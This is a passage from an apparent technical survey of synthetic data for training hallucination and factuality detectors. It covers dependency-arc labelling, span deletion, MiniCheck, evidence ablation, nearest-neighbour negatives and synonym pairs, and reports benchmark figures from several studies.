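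Goyal and Durrett also trained sentence-level and arc-level detectors on similar amounts of data. With the paraphrase data, the sentence-level detector treated gold paraphrases as supported and the three lowest-ranked outputs as entirely unsupported. It ranked 73.9% of the summary pairs correctly, against DAE's 83.6%. This comparison put the sentence-level detector at a disadvantage, because any low-ranked output that was correct gave it a wrong label. In a second comparison, a sentence-level detector trained on 42,000 human-labelled MNLI pairs scored 68.8%. An arc-level detector scored 78.5% after training on 42,000 examples that the paraphrase model had helped to produce from MNLI sentences. The human labels don't explain this gap, but the two training sets still contained different errors, so the gain may come from the generated outputs as well as from judging arcs.

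For a test on paraphrases, Goyal and Durrett had the paraphrase model reword 100 more sentences, labelled the results by hand and chose one correct and one incorrect output for each sentence. DAE and the ELECTRA entailment model both ranked 79.0% of these pairs correctly. Goyal and Durrett suggested that training on data from the same paraphrase model had handicapped DAE rather than helped it. DAE tended to accept arcs that also occurred in the source and reject new ones, possibly because new arcs in this model's outputs had often carried negative labels during training. A correct paraphrase with new wording could therefore score lower than an incorrect one that reused the source's arcs.

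The scores for single arcs showed the same weakness. DAE was better at spotting invented content and swapped subjects and objects than at accepting synonyms. In one paraphrase, it rejected "changes" as a replacement for "variations", even after training on the added synonym pairs. It did score "changes" higher than "latter", a plainly wrong replacement.

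## From 2020: deleting a span from the source

Goyal and Durrett also built training examples for one particular error, an output that adds something its source does not contain. A program can create this error by deleting words from the source, so that the output contains something the source no longer does. Unlike inventing plausible additions, this requires no knowledge of the subject.

### The recipe

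1. Take a sentence x as the output and leave it unchanged.
2. Copy it and delete a random run of consecutive words. The shortened copy x′ is the source.
3. Parse both sentences to get their sets of dependency arcs, d(x) and d(x′).
4. Label every arc that is in d(x) but not in d(x′) as unsupported.

In symbols, each training example is

(x′, x, {(a, 0) : a ∈ d(x) \ d(x′)}),

which gives the source, the output and the labelled arcs, with 0 standing for "unsupported". Deleting "after a two-year renovation" from the museum sentence leaves "The museum reopened on Monday" as the source and produces these labels:

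| Arc in the output | Also in the source? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| reopened → museum (subject) | yes | none |
| reopened → Monday (modifier with "on") | yes | none |
| reopened → renovation (modifier with "after") | no | unsupported |
| renovation → two-year (adjective) | no | unsupported |

The surviving arcs have no label, so training ignores them. Goyal and Durrett labelled such arcs as supported in their word-swap data, but leaving them unlabelled is safer. Suppose the output is "The museum did not reopen on Monday" and the program makes the source by deleting "not". Both sentences contain the arc from "reopen" to "Monday", but the source says the museum did reopen that day, so labelling the arc as supported could be wrong.

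Span deletion produces only negative labels, so a detector trained on it alone could get a perfect training score by rejecting every arc. It therefore has to supplement data that contains supported arcs, as it did when Goyal and Durrett combined it with their paraphrase data.

The published recipe sets no minimum or maximum length for the span. If the program deletes only "a", it removes none of the arcs that Goyal and Durrett count, so the example has no labels to train on. If it deletes most of the sentence, nearly every arc in the output becomes unsupported.

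### Deleting from the source or from the output

Deleting a span from the source and using the full sentence as the output gives the output an unsupported addition. Deleting the span from the output instead only creates an omission.

DAE cannot detect omissions, because it scores only the arcs that are present in the output. Goyal and Durrett give the example of a source sentence about a man who goes jogging in the morning and an output that reads only "In the morning". The source supports every arc in the output, so DAE would give it a high score. More training data would not help, because the output contains no arc that could be labelled to mark the missing jogging.

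Most omissions don't make an output unsupported, but some do. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) studied systems that rewrite sentences to make them easier to read. One of their source sentences permits users to add cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence drops those four words and so seems to permit the same change to the unmodified version, which the source implicitly forbids. An arc-by-arc comparison misses this error because every link between words in the simplified sentence also occurs in the original.

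Omissions are also much more common than additions in this kind of text. Newsela is a collection of news stories that professionals rewrote for less skilled readers. In its test set, crowd workers found nontrivial deletions in 83.7% of the sentence pairs and insertions in 31.3%.

### When the labels are wrong

The labelling rule assumes that an arc loses its support when it disappears. Other cuts to the museum sentence show where this fails. The table assumes that the parser attaches the remaining words in the most natural way.

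| Words deleted | Source that remains | Arcs labelled unsupported | Are the labels right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on Monday | The museum reopened after a two-year renovation. | reopened → Monday | yes |
| two-year | The museum reopened on Monday after a renovation. | renovation → two-year | yes |
| on | The museum reopened Monday after a two-year renovation. | reopened → Monday | no |
| Monday after a | The museum reopened on two-year renovation. | reopened → Monday, reopened → renovation | yes for "Monday", unclear for "renovation" |

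Deleting "on" doesn't change the sentence's meaning, but it changes the arc because the arc's label includes the preposition. In the last row, the deletion makes the sentence ungrammatical. The parser still has to attach "renovation" to something and probably links it to "reopened" through the leftover "on". The original arc with "after" is gone, and a person would struggle to say what the remaining fragment implies.

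Labels can also be wrong when the grammar is intact, because the remaining words may still imply the deleted ones. If the program removes "late" from "The late singer's widow attended", it labels the arc from "singer" to "late" as unsupported. But a widow has outlived her spouse, so the source still implies that the singer is dead. Sentences with "no" or "every" cause a more systematic problem. Removing "under 12" from "No visitors under 12 may enter" leaves "No visitors may enter", which implies the original sentence, so the deletion creates no error.

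Goyal and Durrett's manual check covered only the paraphrase data, so it gives no error rate for span deletion. Later work avoided some of the problems by choosing the cuts more carefully. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues removed information from evidence while keeping the text fluent, and compared what people and models still considered sufficient. Training on these omissions made their models better at recognising insufficient evidence and at judging claims. They also found, as *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes, that models' sensitivity to a gap depends on what is missing, so random cuts probably produce a mixture of easy and hard examples.

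### Which errors span deletion imitates

Span deletion imitates added details, such as a date, a cause or a first name that the source does not give. These were the most common kind of error in Maynez and colleagues' study. The method does not change the output, so the unsupported words are as fluent and plausible as the rest of the sentence, and a detector has to use the source to find them. However, if the deletion breaks the source's grammar, that may reveal that something is missing.

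The recipe does not produce swapped roles, such as the reversed flights in PAWS, because the remaining words keep their order. It also cannot merge two events from different parts of an article, because each source is a piece of a single sentence. Contradictions arise only by accident, as in the example with "not". If the output gives Monday as the date, the source gives either Monday or no date.

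These gaps allow a form of the word-overlap shortcut. Unsupported arcs in this data usually contain a word that the source lacks. A detector can therefore find most of them by checking whether both words of an arc appear in the source, but this check would also reject a correct synonym.

### Swapping the two sides of a simplification

Devaraj and colleagues used deletion to make up for a shortage of natural insertions. Crowd workers had rated insertions in simplified sentences by severity. Level 0 meant no insertion or a trivial one, level 1 meant an insertion that preserved the main idea, and level 2 meant one that did not. The training set had 823 pairs at level 0 but only 104 at level 1 and 40 at level 2.

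To make more pairs, the researchers deleted one phrase at a time from a sentence and swapped the two versions, so that the shorter became the source. They set the level with BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts by comparing their word vectors. A score between 0.6 and 0.8 meant level 1, a score between 0.2 and 0.4 meant level 2, and they discarded all other pairs. They also replaced people's names with pronouns, swapped the versions so that the name looked like an insertion, and labelled these pairs level 1.

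The filter removes nearly identical pairs, where the deletion may have changed little. But BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are, not whether one implies the other. Deleting a long, redundant phrase can lower the score a lot without removing any information, while deleting "not" may barely change the score.

The resulting set had 1,167 synthetic insertions at each level, plus the 823 natural pairs at level 0. Devaraj and colleagues trained a classifier first on this set and then on the human-labelled pairs. It reached an F1 of 36.6 for level 1 and 30.4 for level 2. Without the synthetic data, F1 was near zero for at least one of the two levels.

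The synthetic examples therefore helped, but they did not replace natural ones. A separate classifier for deletions, trained with no synthetic data on 356 natural examples at level 1 and 204 at level 2, scored 57.1 and 52.1. Some of that difference may come from the test set, where deletions are more common, so a given false-alarm rate lowers F1 less. The design of the synthetic set may also have limited its value. Its level-0 pairs were real simplifications, often with reworded text, whereas its insertions were copies that differed by a phrase or a name. A classifier could learn to recognise the near-copies instead of the added information.

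### MiniCheck: withholding a supporting sentence

Deleting one statement from a longer source often leaves its content implied elsewhere in the text. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) therefore removed whole sentences and had GPT-4 check whether the remaining text still supported the claim. They used two procedures, one starting from a claim and the other from a document.

The claim-to-document procedure begins with a human-written sentence from Wikipedia:

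1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, short statements that each make a single point.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that mentions all these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the sentences left out. The researchers keep such a document only if GPT-4 finds that the other sentence of the pair, together with the claim's remaining facts, does not imply the fact in question.
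5. A program pairs every document with the full claim and with smaller claims made from some of its facts.

One claim is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. According to the documents, the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and a renovation doubled its capacity. The documents never give the figure 3,000, so a detector has to combine the two statements.

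| Document | "More than 5,000 stayed there" | "The capacity is 3,000" | Full claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | supported | supported | supported |
| without the doubling | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| without the earlier capacity | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| without the number of people | unsupported | supported | unsupported |

Each claim appears with both labels, so a detector cannot predict the label from the claim alone. Word matching is not enough either, because even the supporting document does not contain the number 3,000.

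In the step 4 check, GPT-4 classified 53% of the documents written without one of the sentences as still supporting the claim, and Tang and colleagues discarded them. If they had skipped the check and labelled all the documents unsupported, as span deletion does with lost arcs, more than half of the labels would have been wrong by GPT-4's classification. The error rate for Goyal and Durrett's data may well be lower, since a single sentence has less room to repeat information.

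The document-to-claim procedure uses real news articles, which makes the sources more realistic. The researchers divided each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarised each part in one sentence. They removed sentences from each part one at a time, and GPT-4 checked every atomic fact of the summary against what was left. The summary becomes an unsupported claim if at least one of its facts has lost its support. If the removed sentence was irrelevant, the result is another supported example. The researchers also paired each summary with the other two parts of its article, which may support some of the same facts.

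Both procedures depend on GPT-4's judgement, which is imperfect. Three of the researchers labelled 40 examples from each set without seeing the automatic labels and then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels were right for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the document-to-claim examples. A single human annotator was right 85% and 88% of the time respectively, so some of the errors arise because the cases are hard to judge. In one, the claim is that a woman lived with a man in a Scottish village and later married him there, but the document mentions only that they lived there after the wedding.

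### What MiniCheck gained

Tang and colleagues produced 14,000 examples, half from each procedure. They added 21,000 examples that earlier models had got wrong, taken from the entailment dataset ANLI, and trained Flan-T5, a 770-million-parameter model, on the combined set. To test it, they assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets in which people had labelled real claims, nearly all written by language models. Their best detector scored an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 64.9% for the 2021 version of DAE. Running it on the 13,000 test examples cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

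The benefit of the synthetic data depends on how the user sets the threshold. The table compares a fixed threshold with one tuned on labelled examples from each dataset. AlignScore is an earlier detector trained on 4.7 million examples from many tasks.

| Training data | Fixed threshold | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI examples only | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| ANLI and synthetic examples | 74.7% | 75.1% |
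| AlignScore's data only | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| AlignScore's data and synthetic examples | 72.7% | 73.7% |

Adding the synthetic data to ANLI raised the score by 14.8 points with the standard fixed threshold and by 6.0 points with tuned thresholds. More than half of the larger gain therefore came from the detector's output scores suiting the standard threshold better. The smaller gain is a better measure of how much the detector improved at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, but the larger one still matters in practice because many users have no labelled examples for tuning.

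Either half of the synthetic data alone provided most of the benefit. With a fixed threshold, the detector scored 72.7% without the claim-to-document examples and 71.5% without the document-to-claim examples.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether their elaborate construction was necessary. They had GPT-4 write supporting and non-supporting documents directly, or insert errors into summaries, and trained models on the results. On held-out claim-to-document examples, the model trained on edited summaries did worse than guessing. However, that test favours their own method, because they used it to build the test examples.

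MiniCheck shares a limitation with span deletion, in that most of its unsupported claims lack evidence in the source and few contradict it. Tang and colleagues did not treat contradictions as a separate class because they are rare in the benchmark, so the results provide little evidence of how well the detector would handle a collection with many contradictions.

### Withholding evidence in 2025 and 2026

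Checking every shortened document with a large model takes a lot of computation. *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2025) avoids this with a table that records which sentences of a document support which atomic facts. A program picks random sentences as the source and looks up whether they support a given fact. The method extracts the facts from a summary of the document, partly so that each fact is less likely to depend on several sentences. MiniCheck instead spreads each fact over two sentences, which makes the examples harder but requires a new check after every removal.

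Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, applied the idea to language models that check claims against a document and cite the relevant sentences. Such a model may recognise a claim from its earlier training and give the right verdict without using the document. Their training method, REAL, presents every claim c twice, once with all the sentences S of the document and once without the evidence E. The loss is

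−log P(l, E | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S \ E).

The first term rewards giving the correct verdict l ("support" or "refute") along with the right evidence. The second rewards answering "not enough information" (NEI) and citing no evidence once the evidence has been removed.

To test the result, Deng and colleagues removed the sentences a model had cited and asked it about the same claim again. They measured sensitivity as 1 − a₁/a₀, where a₀ and a₁ are the model's accuracy before and after the removal, both judged against the original verdict. A model that relies on its evidence should score close to 100%. On FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.8% without special training, 10.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 99.1% after REAL. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much less responsive to missing evidence, though it raised accuracy on complete documents from 83.1% to 96.2%.

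The comparison exaggerates how much evidence removal itself helps. Deng and colleagues excluded FEVER's own "not enough information" claims, so ordinary fine-tuning gave the model no examples of that answer. Other examples of missing evidence might have helped too, although the choice of examples matters. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a classifier on examples in which a fixed marker replaced the missing evidence. It identified such examples perfectly, but its F1 for "not enough information" was zero when a claim needed several facts and only one was missing. Removing part of a source at least leaves the detector related text to examine.

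Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, REAL lowered accuracy on complete documents by half a point on FEVER and by 9.6 points on Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about the climate. It raised accuracy by one point on Check-COVID.

Deng and colleagues faced the same labelling problem as their predecessors. FEVER's annotators marked only enough evidence to settle each claim, so a document may still support a claim after the marked sentences are deleted. The researchers had three language models search each document independently for more evidence, and added the sentences that at least two of them selected. Without this step, the F1 for finding evidence on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, fell from 70.8 to 52.7. The researchers attributed such losses to evidence left in the shortened documents. But adding the extra evidence to ordinary fine-tuning, with nothing removed from the documents,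 raised F1 by almost as much, from 53.7 to 69.7. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on more complete lists of evidence, and only a small part from correcting wrong "not enough information" labels.

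## 2020: nearest-neighbour sentences as unsupported text, synonym pairs as supported text

A detector trained on span deletion can do well by rejecting output words that the source lacks. This rule of thumb fails when an output reuses the source's words to say something else, and when it says the same thing in new words. Goyal and Durrett made a further set of training pairs for each case:

| | Supported output | Unsupported output |
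|---|---|---|
| Source's words | copied sentence (rule works) | nearest-neighbour pair (rule fails) |
| Other words | synonym pair (rule fails) | random pair (rule works) |

If the source is "The museum reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation", an output that changes "museum" to "library" and one that changes "renovation" to "refurbishment" both keep eight of its nine words, but only the second is supported. Counting shared words cannot distinguish the two outputs, so a detector trained on both kinds of pair has to learn which replacements keep the meaning.

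### Nearest-neighbour pairs

This recipe needs only a collection of sentences:

1. Take a sentence x as the source.
2. Find the other sentence x′ in the dataset that has the highest single-word overlap with x, and use it as the output.
3. Label every arc of x′ as unsupported.

In the notation used for span deletion, each example is

(x, x′, {(a, 0) : a ∈ d(x′)}).

Span deletion leaves an arc unlabelled if it occurs in both sentences, but here even those arcs get a negative label. If the dataset contains "The library reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation", the museum sentence produces these labels:

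| Arc in the output | Also in the source? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| reopened → library (subject) | no | unsupported |
| reopened → Monday (modifier with "on") | yes | unsupported |
| reopened → renovation (modifier with "after") | yes | unsupported |
| renovation → two-year (adjective) | yes | unsupported |

The last three labels are right if the museum and the library are separate buildings with separate renovations, because the source then contains nothing about the library. But if the summarizer wrote "library" by mistake for "museum", the date and the renovation are correct and the labels are wrong. Goyal and Durrett assume in their definition that both texts describe the same events unless there is direct evidence against it, but they don't specify whether a different subject counts as such evidence.

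The paraphrase data follows the opposite rule and labels an arc positive if it also occurs in the source. If a low-ranked paraphrase had changed "museum" to "library", the three shared arcs would have positive labels. A detector trained on both sets could therefore be given the same two sentences with conflicting labels.

The conflict matters more for locating errors than for rejecting whole outputs. A detector trained on neighbours might give low scores to all four arcs instead of only the subject arc. It then rejects the sentence more firmly, but also flags three details that may be correct.

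The paraphrase data sometimes labels an arc as supported because it matches the source, even though its context is wrong. Neighbour pairs make up for this weakness because an arc in them can match the source and still be unsupported.

### Which sentence is nearest

Goyal and Durrett ask for the highest overlap but don't specify whether to count shared words or use a proportion. The choice can change which sentence the search returns. The table compares four invented candidates with the museum sentence, counting each distinct word once.

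| Candidate | Words shared | Share of candidate's words | Share of all words in the pair | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation. | 8 | 89% | 80% | no |
| The museum reopened on Monday following a two-year renovation. | 8 | 89% | 80% | yes |
| The museum reopened on Monday. | 5 | 100% | 56% | yes |
| The museum, closed for a two-year renovation after a fire, reopened on Monday with a new wing. | 9 | 60% | 60% | only in part |

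Counting shared words favours the long last sentence, because a longer sentence can contain more of the source's words. The share of the candidate's words that appear in the source favours the short third sentence, which the source fully supports. Dividing the count by the number of distinct words in the pair ties the library sentence with a harmless rewording. With any of these measures, the program can label a supported statement as unsupported.

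Common words also inflate the overlap. "The minister resigned on Monday after a vote" shares five of its eight words with the museum sentence, but four of those five are "the", "on", "after" and "a". None of its arcs occurs in the source, so all the negative labels are right, but the example is easy. The labels are most doubtful for very close neighbours, which are also the most useful for training a detector not to rely on shared words.

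A small change can be harder to detect in a longer sentence because more of the words are shared. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared pairs of English sentences that differed by one phrase and found that they shared more than 60% of their words when they were five words long, and more than 91% when they averaged 23.4 words. A long neighbour with one wrong name would therefore give the detector many matching arcs with negative labels. Goyal and Durrett's data probably contains fewer of these cases than news text would, because the Czech-English collection behind *ParaNMT-50M* averages only 13.3 words per English sentence and draws heavily on film subtitles. But short, formulaic dialogue may bring more near-duplicates with the same meaning.

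### Why random pairs are too easy

Random pairs would have more accurate labels, since two sentences picked at random rarely support each other. However, a detector can reject most of them based on the difference in topic.

Research on finding translations shows the drawback of such easy examples. In *Effective Parallel Corpus Mining using Bilingual Sentence Embeddings*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2018) trained encoders to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, and to give wrong candidates less similar ones. For "Oil and gas investments", one random Spanish candidate advertised a monthly rent. A closer one, "Petróleo y gas", leaves out only "investments". The researchers found these closer candidates, known as hard negatives, by searching with an encoder already trained on random ones.

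They then asked each encoder to pick out the right translation from 10 million random alternatives:

| Wrong candidates in training | English to French | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.5% | 67.8% |
| More random ones | 70.7% | 70.5% |
| Random, plus five hard negatives per sentence | 78.3% | 73.5% |

The French gain came almost entirely from the closeness of the candidates, because extra random ones added only 0.2 points. For Spanish, extra random candidates accounted for nearly half the gain. Guo and colleagues searched for hard negatives for only 20% of their training data because the search was slow.

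Random candidates also made a poor test. When each encoder had to find the right translation among only 99 wrong ones, accuracy quickly rose to 99.9% and no longer showed a difference between the training methods.

Even with hard negatives, the encoder still often accepted translations that covered only part of a sentence. Guo and colleagues attributed this to having too few examples of that kind. *Bicleaner AI* (Zaragoza-Bernabeu, Bañón and colleagues, 2022), which describes a program for filtering translated text collected from the web, created partial translations directly. Earlier versions of the program had learned only from random mismatches. For each correct translation, the new version trains on ten wrong ones: three random sentences, three copies with words left out and four with some words replaced by others of similar frequency. The copies with missing words resemble span deletion.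 None of the ten comes from a search for a similar sentence, so this method avoids the risk of picking another correct translation, although a small edit may still leave the meaning intact.

### How close a corpus can get

In a small corpus, even the nearest sentence may not be very similar. *ParaNMT-50M* describes an experiment in which an encoder learned to separate each sentence from the most similar wrong one in a pool. With a pool of 100 pairs, the match for "sir, i'm just trying to protect" was "i mean, colonel". With 4,000 pairs, it was "just trying to survive. on instinct." The larger pool also produced better encoders. For one type of network, the correlation between its similarity scores and human ratings rose from 0.815 to 0.850.

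Even the better match shares only three words with the original sentence. Such distant neighbours cause a problem when combined with synonym pairs, which keep most of their words. Supported examples would then mostly have high overlap and unsupported ones low overlap, so the detector could separate them by counting shared words. The combined data would strengthen the shortcut that each recipe was meant to weaken. To prevent this, the neighbours need to overlap with their sources about as much as the synonym pairs do.

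### Searching by words or by embeddings

Guo and colleagues searched for neighbours by comparing embeddings, vectors that represent whole sentences. This method can find related sentences that share no words. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) reports a test in which synonyms replaced the items named in a small collection of texts. The score of BM25, a standard word-matching method, fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%.

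Word search misses synonyms, which is partly an advantage when making unsupported outputs. The *ParaNMT-50M* pair "greetings, all!" and "hello everyone!" has no words in common, so a word search would not match the two sentences. An embedding search might, and one would then be wrongly labelled as unsupported by the other. Word search also finds the examples that a detector relying on word overlap is most likely to get wrong. But it treats "looked" and "looking" as different words, and unless it gives common words less weight, it can rank a sentence with the same articles and prepositions above one about the same event.

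The two methods overlap in practice. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) found a moderate to strong correlation between how much wording two sentences shared and how similar their embeddings were, so an embedding search also tends to favour shared wording.

### How often close neighbours have the wrong label

Goyal and Durrett's manual check of their labels did not include neighbour pairs. Research on search engines offers some evidence that such pairs can be mislabelled. Researchers train search models on a query, a passage that answers it and similar passages assumed not to answer it. Annotators usually mark only a few relevant passages, so some of the passages treated as wrong answers are right. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, describes these false negatives as a direct result of looking for harder examples.

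Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o-mini to look for such false negatives in six collections and GPT-4o to check the results. In MS MARCO, a large set of search queries, 67% of the training examples had at least one false negative according to the counts in the paper's table, although the figure in its text is 56%. The share was about 33% for Natural Questions, 12% for FEVER and 3% for SciDocsRR, a collection based on scientific papers.

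These figures overstate the share of individual labels that are wrong. An MS MARCO example has 25 supposed negatives on average, and across all collections, 58% of the affected examples contained only one false negative. Relevance is also a looser standard than support, since a passage can help answer a question without implying a particular statement. The large differences between collections still suggest that the risk depends heavily on how repetitive a corpus is and how thoroughly people have labelled it.

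Thakur and colleagues then compared three remedies. The table gives the average ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, on seven test collections that the search model had not seen in training.

| Treatment of false negatives | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.425 |
| Discard the whole training example | 0.423 |
| Discard only the false negatives | 0.431 |
| Relabel them as relevant | 0.445 |

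Relabelling worked best, possibly because it turned confusing examples into useful ones. It could also improve neighbour pairs. A close neighbour that the source supports would become a supported example with familiar wording, and one that is only partly supported could have its arcs labelled separately. This would require a judge that can assess single arcs reliably, which is what Goyal and Durrett were trying to train.

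The survey also describes filters that need less computation, such as excluding candidates too similar to the query. For a hallucination detector, a similarity limit would discard "following" as a replacement for "after", but also "library" for "museum", because both candidates keep the same number of words.

### Synonym pairs from ParaNMT

The synonym recipe addresses the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct rewording. Goyal and Durrett took pairs from *ParaNMT-50M* that had a similar structure but small changes in wording, and labelled every arc of the second sentence as supported:

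(x, h*, {(a, 1) : a ∈ d(h*)}).

To measure similarity of structure, they first matched the words of the two sentences using GloVe, a set of vectors in which each word has one fixed vector whatever its context. They then averaged how far each word had moved. If the word at position i in a sentence of n words matches the word at position m(i) in the other, the average displacement is

D = (1/n) Σᵢ |i − m(i)|.

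For the museum sentence, the measure gives the following results, treating "two-year" as one word:

| Second sentence | Average displacement |
|---|---|
| The museum reopened on Monday after a two-year refurbishment. | 0 |
| The museum finally reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation. | 0.78 |
| After a two-year renovation, the museum reopened on Monday. | 4.44 |

A low limit would keep the first pair and exclude the third, although both are good paraphrases. Goyal and Durrett had made the opposite selection for their paraphrase model. They wanted it to reorder sentences, so they removed pairs with little reordering. They also removed poor translations and sentences of fewer than eight words.

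Displacement does not measure whether the meaning stays the same. Changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" also gives a score of zero if the program matches the two words. The sentence in the second row of the table adds "finally", which is not in the source, yet its words move by less than one place on average. The labels therefore depend on the quality of the original paraphrases.

Two experts rated 100 sentence pairs from each of five automatic-score ranges in *ParaNMT-50M*. The automatic score in the first column is the similarity between the averaged word vectors of the two sentences.

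| Automatic score | Pairs in the collection | Same meaning | Roughly the same | Not equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.2 | 4.0 million | 2% | 6% | 92% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.8 million | 15% | 32% | 53% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.9 million | 33% | 45% | 22% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14.4 million | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 18.0 million | 86% | 13% | 1% |

When each range is weighted by its size, about 56% of the pairs have the same meaning and 16% are not equivalent. The rest differ slightly or lack something important. Synonym pairs probably come mostly from the higher ranges, where the two sentences share more wording. Even in the top range, 14 of the 100 pairs did not have the same meaning, and each could cause a changed detail to be labelled "supported". In one published example, "tons and tons of guys" becomes "dozens of men", which changes the number.

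### Why a dictionary is not enough

A simpler program could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Many words belong to several groups. In "The museum opened a new wing", "extension" would be a good replacement, but "fender" would not, although British English uses "wing" for a car's fender. A program that ignores word sense would label both versions as supported. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) calls for substitutes that fit the context.

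Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, replaced words by hand for this reason. For each of 1,000 sentences, they made one version with a synonym and one with an antonym. Every replacement had to fit the context and match the original word's sense, and neighbouring words such as prepositions sometimes had to change too. They used four online dictionaries and took 72 hours, or more than four minutes per sentence. At that speed, 20,000 sentences would take 1,440 hours.

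WordNet can also miss good replacements. It does not list "great" as a synonym of "good", although either word often works in the same place. Chiang and colleagues ran into this problem when they made a third version of each sentence with a random word. They used WordNet to exclude synonyms and antonyms, but still had to remove other words of similar meaning by hand.

Paraphrase pairs avoid many of these problems because people and translation programs choose words to fit the whole sentence. If the Czech original is about a building, its English translations are unlikely to mention a fender. The pairs can also contain replacements that no dictionary lists, including short phrases. However, they also contain translation errors, which careful dictionary substitution would not introduce.

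### Near-synonyms work in one direction

Some replacements make a statement more general or more specific. For example, "building" is a hypernym of "museum", meaning a word for a broader category. A source that mentions a museum therefore supports an output about a building, but the reverse is not true.

Automatically collected paraphrases contain such changes. Among the phrase pairs that Goyal and Durrett extracted for their earlier paraphrase model, one changes "lingered" to "was" and another changes "might consider" to "would consider". The first loses information but is still supported by the source, while the second turns a possibility into a firmer statement that the source doesn't support. Labelling all paraphrases as supported would accept both changes, and would also accept replacing "was" with "lingered".

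A detector could therefore learn to accept any small change in a familiar structure without checking its meaning. The synonym set cannot prevent this because all its labels are positive. Unsupported replacements in the paraphrase data help prevent it, and close neighbours could help further. But the version that Goyal and Durrett used to rank summaries and paraphrases included the synonym pairs without the neighbours.

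They observed that this version had learned "some bias" towards accepting synonyms and small phrasal substitutions, but it rejected "changes" as a substitute for "variations", so it had not learned every common synonym. Because the set of pairs is finite, a detector still has to rely on what its encoder learned about word meanings during pretraining.

### How encoders treat synonyms, antonyms and random words

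The HEROS dataset offers evidence on this. It contains the versions with synonyms, antonyms and random words, plus versions with a typing error and two kinds of negation. Two of the original words and their replacements were:

| Change | "illegal" becomes | "boosted" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | illegitimate | increased |
| Antonym | legal | lowered |
| Random word | here | affects |
| Typing error | illiegal | booste |

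Even careful replacements do not always fit these categories. The word "affects" counts as a random replacement for "boosts", but something that boosts a person's self-esteem also affects it, so the original arguably supports the more general word.

Chiang and colleagues used 60 sentence encoders to compare the originals with their altered versions, and adjusted the scores for the similarity of random sentences. An encoder's training data largely determined which changes most affected its similarity scores. Encoders trained on questions and answers gave negated sentences high scores, possibly because a statement and its negation can both answer the same question. Most encoders trained on paraphrase collections, which included entailment data, gave much lower scores to negations and antonyms.

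More training data did not necessarily help. One group of encoders had learned from 1.17 billion pairs, but only 0.24% were entailment pairs. Most of these encoders rated a negated sentence as closer to the original than a sentence with one word replaced by a synonym. Encoders trained without labelled pairs also tended to give negations high scores. Further training on entailment data lowered their scores for negations and antonyms and raised them for synonyms, which suggests that labelled contrasts can teach encoders these differences.

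The results also affect the choice of neighbours. An encoder that places negated versions of a sentence closer to it than versions with synonyms is useful for finding unsupported outputs, if the corpus contains any negated versions. An encoder that places the synonym versions closer is more likely to return a supported paraphrase. Overall scores do not distinguish the two kinds of encoder. Two encoders scored 81.07 and 81.12 on standard similarity tests, but only the first gave negated sentences very high similarity.

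These tests are indirect evidence about hallucination detectors. A sentence encoder processes each text separately, and its similarity score is the same in both directions, so the score cannot show that "museum" supports "building" but not the reverse. A detector processes both texts together and can learn this difference if its training data includes it.

Newer studies still find that embedding models have trouble with small changes to a sentence, but they disagree about which changes are hardest. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) suggests that high word overlap may make models overlook a single replacement. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), antonyms were among the changes that confused models most often (31%), and hypernyms confused them least often (about 9%). *ALEE* (2026) tested models in many languages and found that negation was consistently easiest, while hypernyms were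 about as hard as antonyms and swapped roles. Every model it tested failed on some pairs.

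## 2020: two tests of how far the recipes carry

A detector trained on deleted spans may recognise other deleted spans but miss errors that arise in other ways. Two papers from 2020 tested how well detectors trained on one kind of data work on another. In the paper that introduced DAE, Goyal and Durrett trained detectors on four training sets and tested each detector on every kind of data involved. In *Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank*, Briakou and Carpuat (2020) trained detectors on altered English-French sentence pairs, then tested them on unaltered pairs that bilingual people had labelled.

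### Word-swap data for dependency arcs

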